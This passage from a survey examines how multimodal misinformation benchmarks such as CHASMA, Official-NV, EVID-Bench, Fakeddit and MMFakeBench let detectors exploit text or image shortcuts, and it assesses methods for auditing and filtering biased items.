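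A swapped name, by contrast, appears in a sentence that someone wrote about another person or place. If "Chancellor Angela Merkel speaks in Berlin" becomes "Chancellor Serena Williams speaks in Berlin", a language model can detect from the text alone that the name doesn't fit. When the software used CLIP to help choose replacements instead of choosing them at random, the text-only score fell from 82.6% to 65.5%. The combined score fell further, from 91% to 70%, so much of the success on random swaps probably came from names that didn't fit the text.

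Luo and colleagues had found the same problem in TamperedNews, an earlier dataset of news articles with swapped names. The task was to decide which of two articles belonged to an image. They trained BERT on only the names in the articles, without the image. When the swapped people had the same nationality and gender, BERT was right 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the original system, which used the image. When the swapped places were in the same region, BERT scored 96% and the original system 76%.

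A mismatched name is sometimes a fair reason to doubt a caption, such as one that calls Serena Williams a chancellor. But people who want to deceive usually choose names that fit, so a detector that relies on mismatches will miss their captions.

One benefit of name swapping is that it leaves a record of exactly what is false. *Fact-R1* (2025) describes FakeVV, a set of news videos in which software replaced people, places, events and organisations in the titles with ones from similar stories. Each false item includes a note of the change, so researchers can test whether a detector finds the actual error. In GroundLie360, annotators had to mark the errors by hand.

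CHASMA's high text-only score could come from the difference in style between news and Reddit captions, or from detectors memorising repeated captions. Its roughly 1.2 million false pairs use only 145,891 different Reddit captions, each about eight times on average. But the text-only score was nearly as high on CHASMA-D, which has no repeated false captions, so style is the more likely explanation.

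The CHASMA labels aren't all correct either. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked 100 pairs labelled "misleading" and judged that 73 were misinformation in which text and image worked together and 12 were asymmetric. Nine were unclear, such as a clickbait line about house prices. The other six were true by accident, including one that paired "Firemen battling a blaze" with a photograph of firefighters near a fire. At that rate, tens of thousands of true pairs in CHASMA are labelled "misleading".

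### The trace that mismatching leaves

Pairing captions with the wrong photographs removes the clue in the words but creates another in how well the words fit the picture. This clue is very strong when the photographs are chosen at random. Luo and colleagues found that CLIP, without any training on news, picked the right photograph out of five for 97.4% of captions.

Choosing similar photographs made the task harder, but CLIP still tended to rate the true pairs higher. The team therefore filtered the data until CLIP rated the true photograph higher only half the time. A detector they built on the same version of CLIP then scored about 60% on a test that mixed all four methods.

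The filter worked only against that version of CLIP. In their 2024 similarity study, Papadopoulos and colleagues used a larger version and reached 80.7% on the same mixed NewsCLIPpings data with a single similarity score. The two detectors differ in other ways as well, but a filter based on one model gives little protection against a stronger one.

Another approach alters the image and text together. *The Coherence Trap* (2025) presents a dataset, MDSM, in which an AI model receives details of an image edit and writes false text to match, so checking whether the image and text agree is of little use. However, the edited image and the machine-written text may each contain traces of how it was made.

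### What detectors gain from CHASMA

Training on CHASMA improved overall scores on VERITE. The table shows the attention version's results with four choices of training data for miscaptioned images. The out-of-context training pairs always came from NC-t2t.

| Miscaptioned training pairs | All of VERITE | True | Miscaptioned | Out-of-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-NESt | 47.7% | 64.5% | 35.2% | 43.2% |
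| R-NESt | 47.7% | 79.0% | 19.2% | 44.8% |
| CHASMA-D | 49.0% | 81.7% | 13.0% | 52.5% |
| CLIP-NESt and CHASMA-D | 52.1% | 70.7% | 33.4% | 52.2% |

Adding CHASMA-D to CLIP-NESt raised accuracy by 4.4 points. CHASMA-D contains only true and miscaptioned pairs, but the gain came entirely from true and out-of-context pairs, and accuracy on miscaptioned pairs fell slightly. When CHASMA-D was the only source of miscaptioned examples, the detector recognised just 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs in VERITE.

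Detectors did worst on real miscaptioned images when trained on the datasets whose fakes were easiest to identify in the text-only test, and best when trained on CLIP-NESt, which has the weakest clues in its text. A handful of training sets can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if detectors had learned to rely on misfitting names or Reddit style, since VERITE's rewritten captions have little of either.

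### Official news videos with new titles and frames

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Official-NV*, applied both kinds of change to video. They collected 2,500 videos from the Chinese news organisations ChinaNews, CCTV and Xinhua and made four versions of each:

- the original, labelled true
- one whose title GPT-4o had reworded without changing its meaning, also labelled true
- one whose title GPT-4o had changed to mean something different or the opposite, labelled false
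- one with the original title and some frames from a similar video, labelled false

The second version is a sensible control because without it, every machine-written title would be false, and a detector could succeed by recognising GPT-4o's style.

The titles still gave a lot away. The team's own detector scored 71.6% with titles and frames, 68.6% with titles alone and 60.1% with frames alone. The 68.6% is higher than it may seem, because the design limits what titles can reveal. A title-only detector could classify all 5,000 reworded titles correctly, but each original title appears once with the label "true" and once with "false". The most it can score is:

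(5,000 + 2,500) / 10,000 = 75%

Titles alone were therefore enough to gain 18.6 of the 25 points available above guessing. Three detectors that also used the frames scored 85% to 87% at separating the two kinds of reworded title, but only 63% to 64% at separating original videos from those with replaced frames.

GPT-4o wrote both the true and the false reworded titles, so its style can't fully explain this, but the content of the titles probably can. For example, "China seeks to build world's largest national park system" became "China aims to dismantle extensive national park network". An official Chinese broadcaster is unlikely to publish the second title, and a detector can learn what such broadcasters usually report without watching any footage.

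### Generated images

Dataset makers can use generative AI to create a new picture instead of reusing an existing one, which moves the traces of alteration from the text to the image. In Sharma and Patil's modality-drop tests, detectors relied more on images than on text in all three benchmarks (MMFakeBench, VLDBench and MiRAGeNews), most strongly on the AI-generated news in MiRAGeNews.

Their main measure was macro-precision, which is the share of a detector's predictions for each label that are correct, averaged across labels. Across the three benchmarks, removing images lowered it by 13.4 points and removing text by 4.8.

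These losses show how much the detectors relied on each input, which may differ from how much useful information the input contains. Sharma and Patil removed an input only during testing, after the detectors had been trained on both. On VLDBench, accuracy fell to about 50% without images, although the detectors still had the text. A new detector trained on the text alone might do considerably better.

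The pair also tested each detector on the other two benchmarks. These are the average accuracies over all 225 designs:

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 76.6% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| MiRAGeNews | 55.4% | 88.3% | 44.9% |
| VLDBench | 48.7% | 51.4% | 63.9% |

Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews did best on their own benchmark but had an AUC of 0.49 on VLDBench, no better than guessing. Some loss is reasonable, because the benchmarks contain different kinds of misinformation. A detector that recognises generated pictures can't be expected to recognise a misleading article with an ordinary photograph. The 88.3% therefore measures how well detectors spot generated news, and is very little evidence of how well they spot other misinformation.

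### Generated news videos

*From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* gives generated videos their own label. Its dataset starts with 1,687 real and 1,631 fake videos from FakeSV. The researchers call the fakes "cheap fakes" because people made them from existing footage. For each video, real or fake, they kept the text and generated new footage with a model called Hunyuan Video. They matched the footage to the text for false stories, but used exaggerated or misplaced footage for true ones, such as a tsunami for a report of a minor earthquake. A detector has to classify each video as "real", "cheap fake" or "pure synthesis".

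Each text appears once with its original footage and once with generated footage, so a detector can't tell from the text alone which videos are generated. Checking whether the footage matches the text doesn't help much either, because by the team's CLIP-based measure, the generated videos for false stories matched their text almost as well as real news videos did, and better than the cheap fakes.

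The team trained its own detector and then hid the text or the frames during testing. The table gives F1 scores for each label, from 0 to 1:

| Label | Text and frames | Frames only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Cheap fake | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Pure synthesis | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

With frames alone, the detector classified generated videos almost perfectly but often confused real videos with cheap fakes. Even the text-only score of 0.62 is below the 0.67 it would get by always answering "pure synthesis".

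The detector's score of 0.98 is good evidence that it recognises traces of generation, but can't be evidence that it recognises falsehood, because half of the generated videos accompany true stories and none are labelled "real".

Some of the traces may also be accidental. Every generated video lasts five seconds, while FakeSV's last 40 seconds on average. The detector receives 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, so the frames from a generated video will usually look much more alike. Shortening the real videos to five seconds would show whether this matters.

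The detector has learned more than the peculiarities of one generator. The team used the same prompts with five other generators, and the detector correctly labelled 287 of the 307 resulting videos. It was right about all 62 videos from Kling but only 47 of the 61 from Sora, and it labelled 12 of the other 14 Sora videos as cheap fakes.

A better test of whether a detector recognises falsehood needs generated footage in both true and false items, so that the detector has to consider the claim and can't treat generated footage as a sign of falsehood. *VMD-FACT*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, introduces such a dataset, called RAVM. It contains real videos along with items in which AI has altered the claim, the video, the sound or the match between them. The paper's supplement shows generated videos with both labels. One accompanies a true report about a missing cat,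 and another accompanies a false claim that the world's biggest beer festival takes place in Berlin.

Six general-purpose language models that saw only RAVM's claims judged 49% to 65% of them correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the false claims are realistic. But the models weren't trained on RAVM, so they could not have learned patterns specific to its claims. Training a claim-only detector on part of the dataset would be a stricter check.

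Training on traces of generation may make a model worse at using facts. *VideoVeritas* (2026) warns that models trained to detect generated video can apply a formula in cases where general-purpose models would reason correctly about what is possible. It includes more than 200 real and fake videos from TikTok, YouTube and Bilibili that people can check against objective facts. The paper describes this kind of test as neglected.

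### Removing items that models can solve by looking

In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove visible clues altogether. Their benchmark, EVID-Bench, contains 222 manipulated videos. For some, nine professional editors cut, reordered or combined genuine footage, for instance by moving a victim's retaliation to before the attack. For others, the researchers used AI to swap a face, change an object or insert a generated scene.

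Three researchers reviewed each video, and then the team showed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team kept an AI-altered video in the benchmark only if neither model could identify the change, and an edited video only if both models interpreted it in the false way the editors intended. The team revised or discarded the rest.

A detector then has to search the web for related videos and explain what is false. Each video has three to five false points, and three AI models decide by majority vote whether the explanation covers each one. This is much more demanding than choosing between "true" and "false". A detector would get no credit for calling every video manipulated. It would also get none for finding the original footage without explaining what is false, which was a common failure.

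In June 2026, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4% of the points and every point in 43.2% of the videos. On a subset of 54 videos, three people with video-editing experience found 57.5% of the points and every point in 37.0% of the videos. GPT-5.5 found between 82% and 99% of the points in the three kinds of video that combined several sources, but only 11% to 17% in the three kinds with AI alterations. The models often detected the added material but misidentified it as genuine footage from another video.

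That result looks very different from the 0.98 for generated news videos, but the two tests have little in common. In EVID-Bench, AI changed only part of each video, and the filter had already removed the changes that two leading models could see. The general-purpose models also had no special training in recognising generated footage. Two existing detectors of AI-generated images either missed nearly all the manipulated videos or, with a more sensitive setting, wrongly flagged 55% and 78% of 60 authentic ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Anthropic models, wrongly flagged only 5% of the authentic videos when they could search.

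The filter makes the benchmark harder than ordinary manipulated video, so its scores don't measure how many such videos a model would catch on a social network. The filter will also become less effective as models improve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future models may detect some of the changes without searching, much as the larger version of CLIP got past the filter in NewsCLIPpings. Stronger models have already come out since June 2026. Before testing one of them on EVID-Bench, researchers should run the model on the videos without search and set aside any it can solve that way.

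## Measuring bias one item at a time in Fakeddit and MMFakeBench

EVID-Bench filtered out easy videos during construction. For a finished dataset, a text-only baseline can show that the text reveals too much about the labels, but its overall score doesn't identify the items responsible. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tried to find those items automatically in Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, two collections of images with text, so that researchers could remove them.

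### Fakeddit's labels

Fakeddit contains about 1.06 million posts from 22 subreddits, the themed forums that make up Reddit. About 683,000 of the posts have both an image and text. In *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) gave every post the label they had chosen for its subreddit. Posts from "usnews" and "mildlyinteresting" count as true, and posts from "theonion" as satire. Posts from "pareidolia", where people share objects that seem to have faces, count as "false connection". In "photoshopbattles", the original photographs are true and the edited versions that users post in reply are "manipulated content". The simplest version of the labels counts both a photograph of a house that looks like a face and a doctored photograph as "fake".

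The Fakeddit team left out posts with a score below 1 and read ten random posts from each subreddit. If any didn't fit the subreddit's theme, they dropped the subreddit. This tests whether posts belong in their subreddit, but not whether they are true. When two of the researchers sorted 150 posts into the six categories by hand, Cohen's kappa was only 0.54, and they concluded that some posts fit more than one category.

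They also deleted words that reveal the subreddit, such as "PsBattle". But Zhou and colleagues found that "psbattle" was one of the most useful words for predicting the label, so the text they used must still have contained it.

In the original Fakeddit experiments, detectors scored 86.4% with text alone and 80.7% with images alone. Nakamura and colleagues tried four ways of combining the two. One scored 89.1%, but the other three scored between 85.5% and 85.7%, slightly below text alone. Whether Fakeddit shows unimodal bias therefore depends partly on how the detector combines text and images.

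### MMFakeBench's mixed sources

The 11,000 pairs in *MMFakeBench* come from many places:

- 30% have a false text and an image that supports it. The texts come from PolitiFact, the celebrity-news checker GossipCop, FEVER and ChatGPT.
- 10% have a true text and a false image. Half of these images are edited pictures from Fakeddit, and AI generated the other half, including one of the Queen's face in the Thames.
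- 30% have a text and an image that don't match, mostly because someone changed or replaced one of them.
- 30% are real, and come from news outlets, Fakeddit and a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

None of the real pairs come from FEVER, PolitiFact or GossipCop, so a detector could learn to label sentences in FEVER's style as false without any information about their subject.

In the audit, Lin and colleagues trained a language model on only the texts of some MMFakeBench pairs, and it classified all 400 held-out pairs correctly. A model that saw only the images also scored 100%. But the text alone can't show that a true caption has been paired with the wrong photograph, and an ordinary photograph can't show that its caption is a rumour. Either the models used signs of where the items came from as a shortcut, or the experiment had a flaw, such as an overlap between the training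 and test items. The team treats the perfect scores mainly as a technical problem for its method.

### Scoring an item with Shapley values

The audit uses three methods to sort items into image-biased, text-biased and balanced. The first compares three detectors, which receive the text, the image or both. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add over all the orders in which the team could assemble. With two modalities there are only two orders, so the text's score is:

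text score = ½ × [V(text) − V(nothing)] + ½ × [V(both) − V(image)]

If the detector's answer was right, V is the number of modalities it received. Otherwise V is 0, so V(nothing) is always 0. The image's score uses the same formula with text and image swapped.

Suppose the text alone gives the right answer, the image alone gives the wrong one, and both together give the right one. Then V(text) is 1, V(image) is 0 and V(both) is 2. The text scores ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 0) = 1.5, and the image scores ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The text scores higher, so the item is text-biased. If the two scores were equal, the item would be balanced.

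| Text alone | Image alone | Both | Text score | Image score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1.5 | 0.5 | Text-biased |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 0.5 | 1.5 | Image-biased |
| Right | Right | Right | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | Balanced |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | Balanced, by the rule |

The method puts the third and fourth rows in the same category, though they describe opposite situations. A detector can classify items in the third row from either modality alone but needs both for items in the fourth, which is what a test of image-text detection should require. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't sensibly classify the items in the last row, which no detector gets right.

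This happens because V(both) cancels out when you subtract one score from the other, leaving V(text) − V(image). The category therefore depends only on the two single-modality detectors, so replacing the image-text detector shouldn't change any item's category. When the team replaced it, the method's agreement with human judges stayed at 48.7% on MMFakeBench but fell from 71.7% to 68.7% on Fakeddit. The formula can't explain that drop. Perhaps the team treated the items in the last row differently.

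Lucky guesses are another problem when there are only two labels. If an item requires both modalities, each single-modality detector can only guess, and will be right about half the time. If the detectors guess independently, exactly one will be right on about half of these items, and the method will classify those items as biased.

*Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scoring to find the modality that a model underused in each training item, such as the picture in a clip where a motorcycle is hard to see, and to train the model more on that modality. Whether an item needs both modalities matters less for that purpose than it does here.

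A variant of the calculation can separate the two situations. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, point out that ordinary Shapley values give each modality half of their joint effect. They keep that effect as a third score:

joint effect = V(both) − V(text) − V(image) + V(nothing)

With the audit's values, the joint effect is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when either modality alone is enough, and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when a detector needs both. Hasić and colleagues tested their full method on coloured digits and medical images, and nobody seems to have tried it on a misinformation dataset.

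### Attention, causal paths and a vote

The audit's second method estimates how strongly each part of the input influences the answer given by MiniCPM-V 2.6, an AI model that reads images and text. It traces this influence through attention, which the model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input. The method totals the influence of the image parts and the text parts separately, then converts the totals into shares. An item counts as balanced if the shares differ by less than 25 percentage points.

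The team's first author set this threshold by judging 20 items. The results depend even more on the decision to add up the influences. When the team averaged them instead, the method classified 99% of Fakeddit and all of MMFakeBench as text-biased, because an image has many more parts than a caption and most of them show background.

The third method is causal. AI models divide the image into its main object and its background, and the text into its keywords and the remaining words. The method then estimates how much each piece affects the prediction, both directly and in combination with the other modality. If the largest effect is a direct effect of the image or the text, the method classifies the item as biased towards that modality.

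Each item gets the category that at least two of the three methods assign to it. If all three assign different categories, the item gets the largest category, which was "balanced" in both datasets.

### Agreement with people

Three graduate students in computer science judged 300 items from each dataset. They found 75% of the Fakeddit items balanced, 15% image-biased and 10% text-biased. For MMFakeBench, the figures were 74%, 13% and 13%. The table shows how often each method put an item in the same category as the judges did.

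| Method | Fakeddit | MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Always "balanced" | about 75% | 73.7% |
| Shapley values | 71.7% | 48.7% |
| Attention | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Causal paths | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| Vote | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Vote, different image detector | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Vote, different image-text detector | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Vote, different text detector | 74.7% | 63.0% |

No single method beat the baseline of calling every item balanced. With the first set of detectors, the vote beat it by about 4 points on Fakeddit and 10 on MMFakeBench. Replacing any one of those detectors put the vote below the baseline on MMFakeBench. On Fakeddit, replacing the image-text detector left the vote slightly ahead, replacing the text detector left it roughly tied with the baseline, and replacing the image detector put it behind. Using three detectors of each kind didn't solve the problem either, since the vote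 then agreed with the judges on 73.3% of the Fakeddit items.

Overall agreement with the judges can rise even when a method stops distinguishing between items. In the experiment with large AI models, the models had perfect scores on MMFakeBench with either modality, so the Shapley method classified all 300 items as balanced. Its agreement with the judges still rose from 48.7% to 73.7%.

The vote was also much better at detecting text bias than image bias. On MMFakeBench, it identified 36 of the roughly 40 items that the judges considered text-biased, but only 9 of the roughly 40 they considered image-biased. Lin and colleagues found that it often missed edited or generated pictures that look seamless but show something false.

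A further test supports the text-biased category more than the image-biased one. The team hid parts of the input from the image-text detector it had used in the audit. Hiding 60% of the text lowered accuracy by 28.6 points on MMFakeBench's text-biased items and by only 1.2 points on the image-biased ones, as expected if the labels are right. But hiding 60% of the image lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on the text-biased items and by 3.6 on the image-biased ones, so the detector did not seem to depend more on the image for the image-biased items.

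### What the judges had to imagine

The judges saw the image and text together and rated, from 0 to 5, how far the image allowed a prediction without the text, how far the text allowed one without the image, and how far the two together allowed one that neither would allow alone. The rating with the highest average decided the category.

The judges agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every category. But they had to judge each caption as if they had not just seen the photograph. A photograph that reveals the answer can make the caption seem uninformative, or clearer than it would have been alone.

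Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, compared several ways of asking people such questions, in tasks like recognising humour and sarcasm. In one method, some people see only the first modality, others only the second and others both, and each person tries to give the right label. This would suit misinformation datasets well, because nobody has to imagine missing information and researchers can compare the answers directly.

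Liang and colleagues also used a rating scheme much like the audit's, but with a fourth question about how far either modality leads to the same prediction. The audit didn't ask this, so its judges had no category for items where either modality is enough. For example, if a caption reports that Hitler has come back to life and the photograph beside it is an obvious fake, a judge might give the first two questions a 5 and the third a 0, and the item would count as biased. The Shapley method would call the same item balanced if both single-modality detectors were right. The judges and the method can therefore disagree even when neither is wrong about the item.

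### Why another check found so little balance

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 300 Fakeddit posts for their 2023 study and got a very different result. They judged about 45% to be asymmetric misinformation, in which the falsehood lies in one modality, mostly because the image had been manipulated. Only about 14% were misinformation in which the image and text worked together. The remaining 40% or so were mostly memes, visual jokes and similar posts that people wouldn't usually call misinformation. The researchers labelled the posts themselves and describe the figures as a rough estimate, but the difference between 14% and 75% is too large to be sampling error.

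Papadopoulos and colleagues asked where the falsehood was, while the audit's judges rated what they needed to make a prediction. If a post contains a skilfully edited photograph, the falsehood is in the image, but a viewer may need the caption to find out what the photograph is supposed to show. Papadopoulos and colleagues would call this post asymmetric, and the audit's judges could reasonably call it balanced.

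The samples probably differed too. The 2023 percentages add up to about 99%, which leaves no room for true posts, so that sample may have contained only posts labeled "fake". The audit drew from the whole dataset, where about 39% of the image-text posts are labeled "true". A viewer usually has to consider both the picture and the caption before accepting a post, so the judges probably found most true posts balanced.

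A rough calculation suggests that the two results may be compatible once these differences are considered. If 39 of every 100 posts in the audit's sample were true and the judges found all of them balanced, the other 36 balanced posts would be among the 61 fakes, making 59% of the fakes balanced. Jokes often depend on the combination of a picture and its caption, so the judges might have called them balanced too. Adding the 40% of jokes and memes to the 14% in the 2023 estimate gives 54%, close to 59%. Confirming that the results are compatible would require people to classify the same posts by both definitions.

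MMFakeBench shows a similar gap between where the falsehood is and what people need to judge an item. By design, 40% of its items are false in only one modality, but the judges rated only 26% of all items as biased. They must therefore have rated at least about a third of these one-modality fakes as balanced, even if they rated every real and mismatched pair that way. Someone who doesn't know whether a rumour is true may well look to the picture for help.

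### Keeping only the balanced items

Lin and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by keeping only the items that their vote classifies as balanced. In their human check of 300 MMFakeBench items, the judges considered 79 biased. With the best set of detectors, the filter would keep 239 items, including 34 that the judges considered biased. Filtering would therefore lower the biased share from roughly 26% to 14%, leaving a substantial number of biased items in the benchmark.

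Nobody appears to have measured how misinformation detectors perform after such cleaning. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this for intent detection, where a model has to recognise from a video clip whether a speaker is, say, joking, complaining or thanking someone. On the MIntRec dataset, the language model Mistral-7B scored 82.9% with only the transcript, compared with 72.8% for the best model that also used sound and video.

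The team trained three models on the transcripts and tested each clip with models that hadn't trained on it. They removed every clip that at least two of the three models got right, which was about 70% of MIntRec and about half of its larger successor, MIntRec2.0. Some kinds of intent almost disappeared because they are easy to identify from the words alone. For example, people who are thanking someone usually say "thank you". The team then dropped six of MIntRec's 20 categories and three of the 30 in MIntRec2.0.

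For comparison, they trained and tested models on random samples of the same size. They did not train GPT-4o, and they gave its second version six frames from each clip.

| Model and input | MIntRec, random | MIntRec, filtered | MIntRec2.0, random | MIntRec2.0, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, text | 72.2% | 32.4% | 59.3% | 33.6% |
| SDIF, text, sound and video | 59.4% | 22.2% | 59.2% | 19.4% |
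| GPT-4o, text | 73.1% | 44.9% | 50.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o, text and frames | 63.0% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 30.5% |

The last two rows show the most useful result. The frames lowered GPT-4o's score on the random MIntRec clips and made no difference on the random MIntRec2.0 clips, but they helped on both filtered sets. The filtered MIntRec test has only 108 clips, so the gain there is about nine clips. The gain on filtered MIntRec2.0 is smaller in percentage points but covers about 40 of 891 clips. Filtering seems to have produced a test in which the video is more useful.

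The large falls in the other scores are harder to interpret. The random selections rule out the smaller amount of data as the main cause. But a filter that keeps the clips text models get wrong also keeps clips that are ambiguous or mislabeled, so it will lower such models' scores even if the transcripts contain no shortcuts. For example, one speaker says, "Anyway, Zephra asked me to set up a call." The clip is labeled "informing" but models predicted "arranging", and Mullick and colleagues admit that both could seem valid.

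Human annotators also judged the text to be enough for over 80% of the clips they checked in each dataset, a larger share than the filter removed. So some of the remaining clips are probably hard for these models but easy for a person reading the transcript.

The same filter would work much less well on misinformation. Two of three models will rarely guess the right intent out of 20 by chance, but when the only labels are "true" and "false", at least two of three independent guesses will be right half the time. The filter would therefore remove about half of a dataset whose text contained no clues. Requiring all three models to be right would reduce this to an eighth, but would also keep more of the biased items.

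The filter would also have a mixed effect on wrong labels. If annotators labelled items from their captions, a text model could learn to predict those labels, including the wrong ones, and the filter would remove many of the affected items. Random mistakes are harder to predict, so they would make up a larger share of what remained.

Brown and colleagues filter in several rounds. In each round, they train a model on the non-visual part of a test, score each question by how easily the model can answer it without the image, and remove questions. Repeating this makes sense because removing some items can weaken a pattern in the others. For instance, if most false claims containing "did not" are removed, the phrase stops being a useful clue and the remaining ones can stay.

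Filtering would also remove many false claims with incidental pictures. Researchers who want to keep these items could instead report a separate score for each of the audit's categories. They would first need better categories, particularly for items that can be classified from either the text or the image alone. Showing the text and image to separate groups of people, as Liang and colleagues did, would be a practical way to check the categories on a few hundred items before applying them to a whole dataset.
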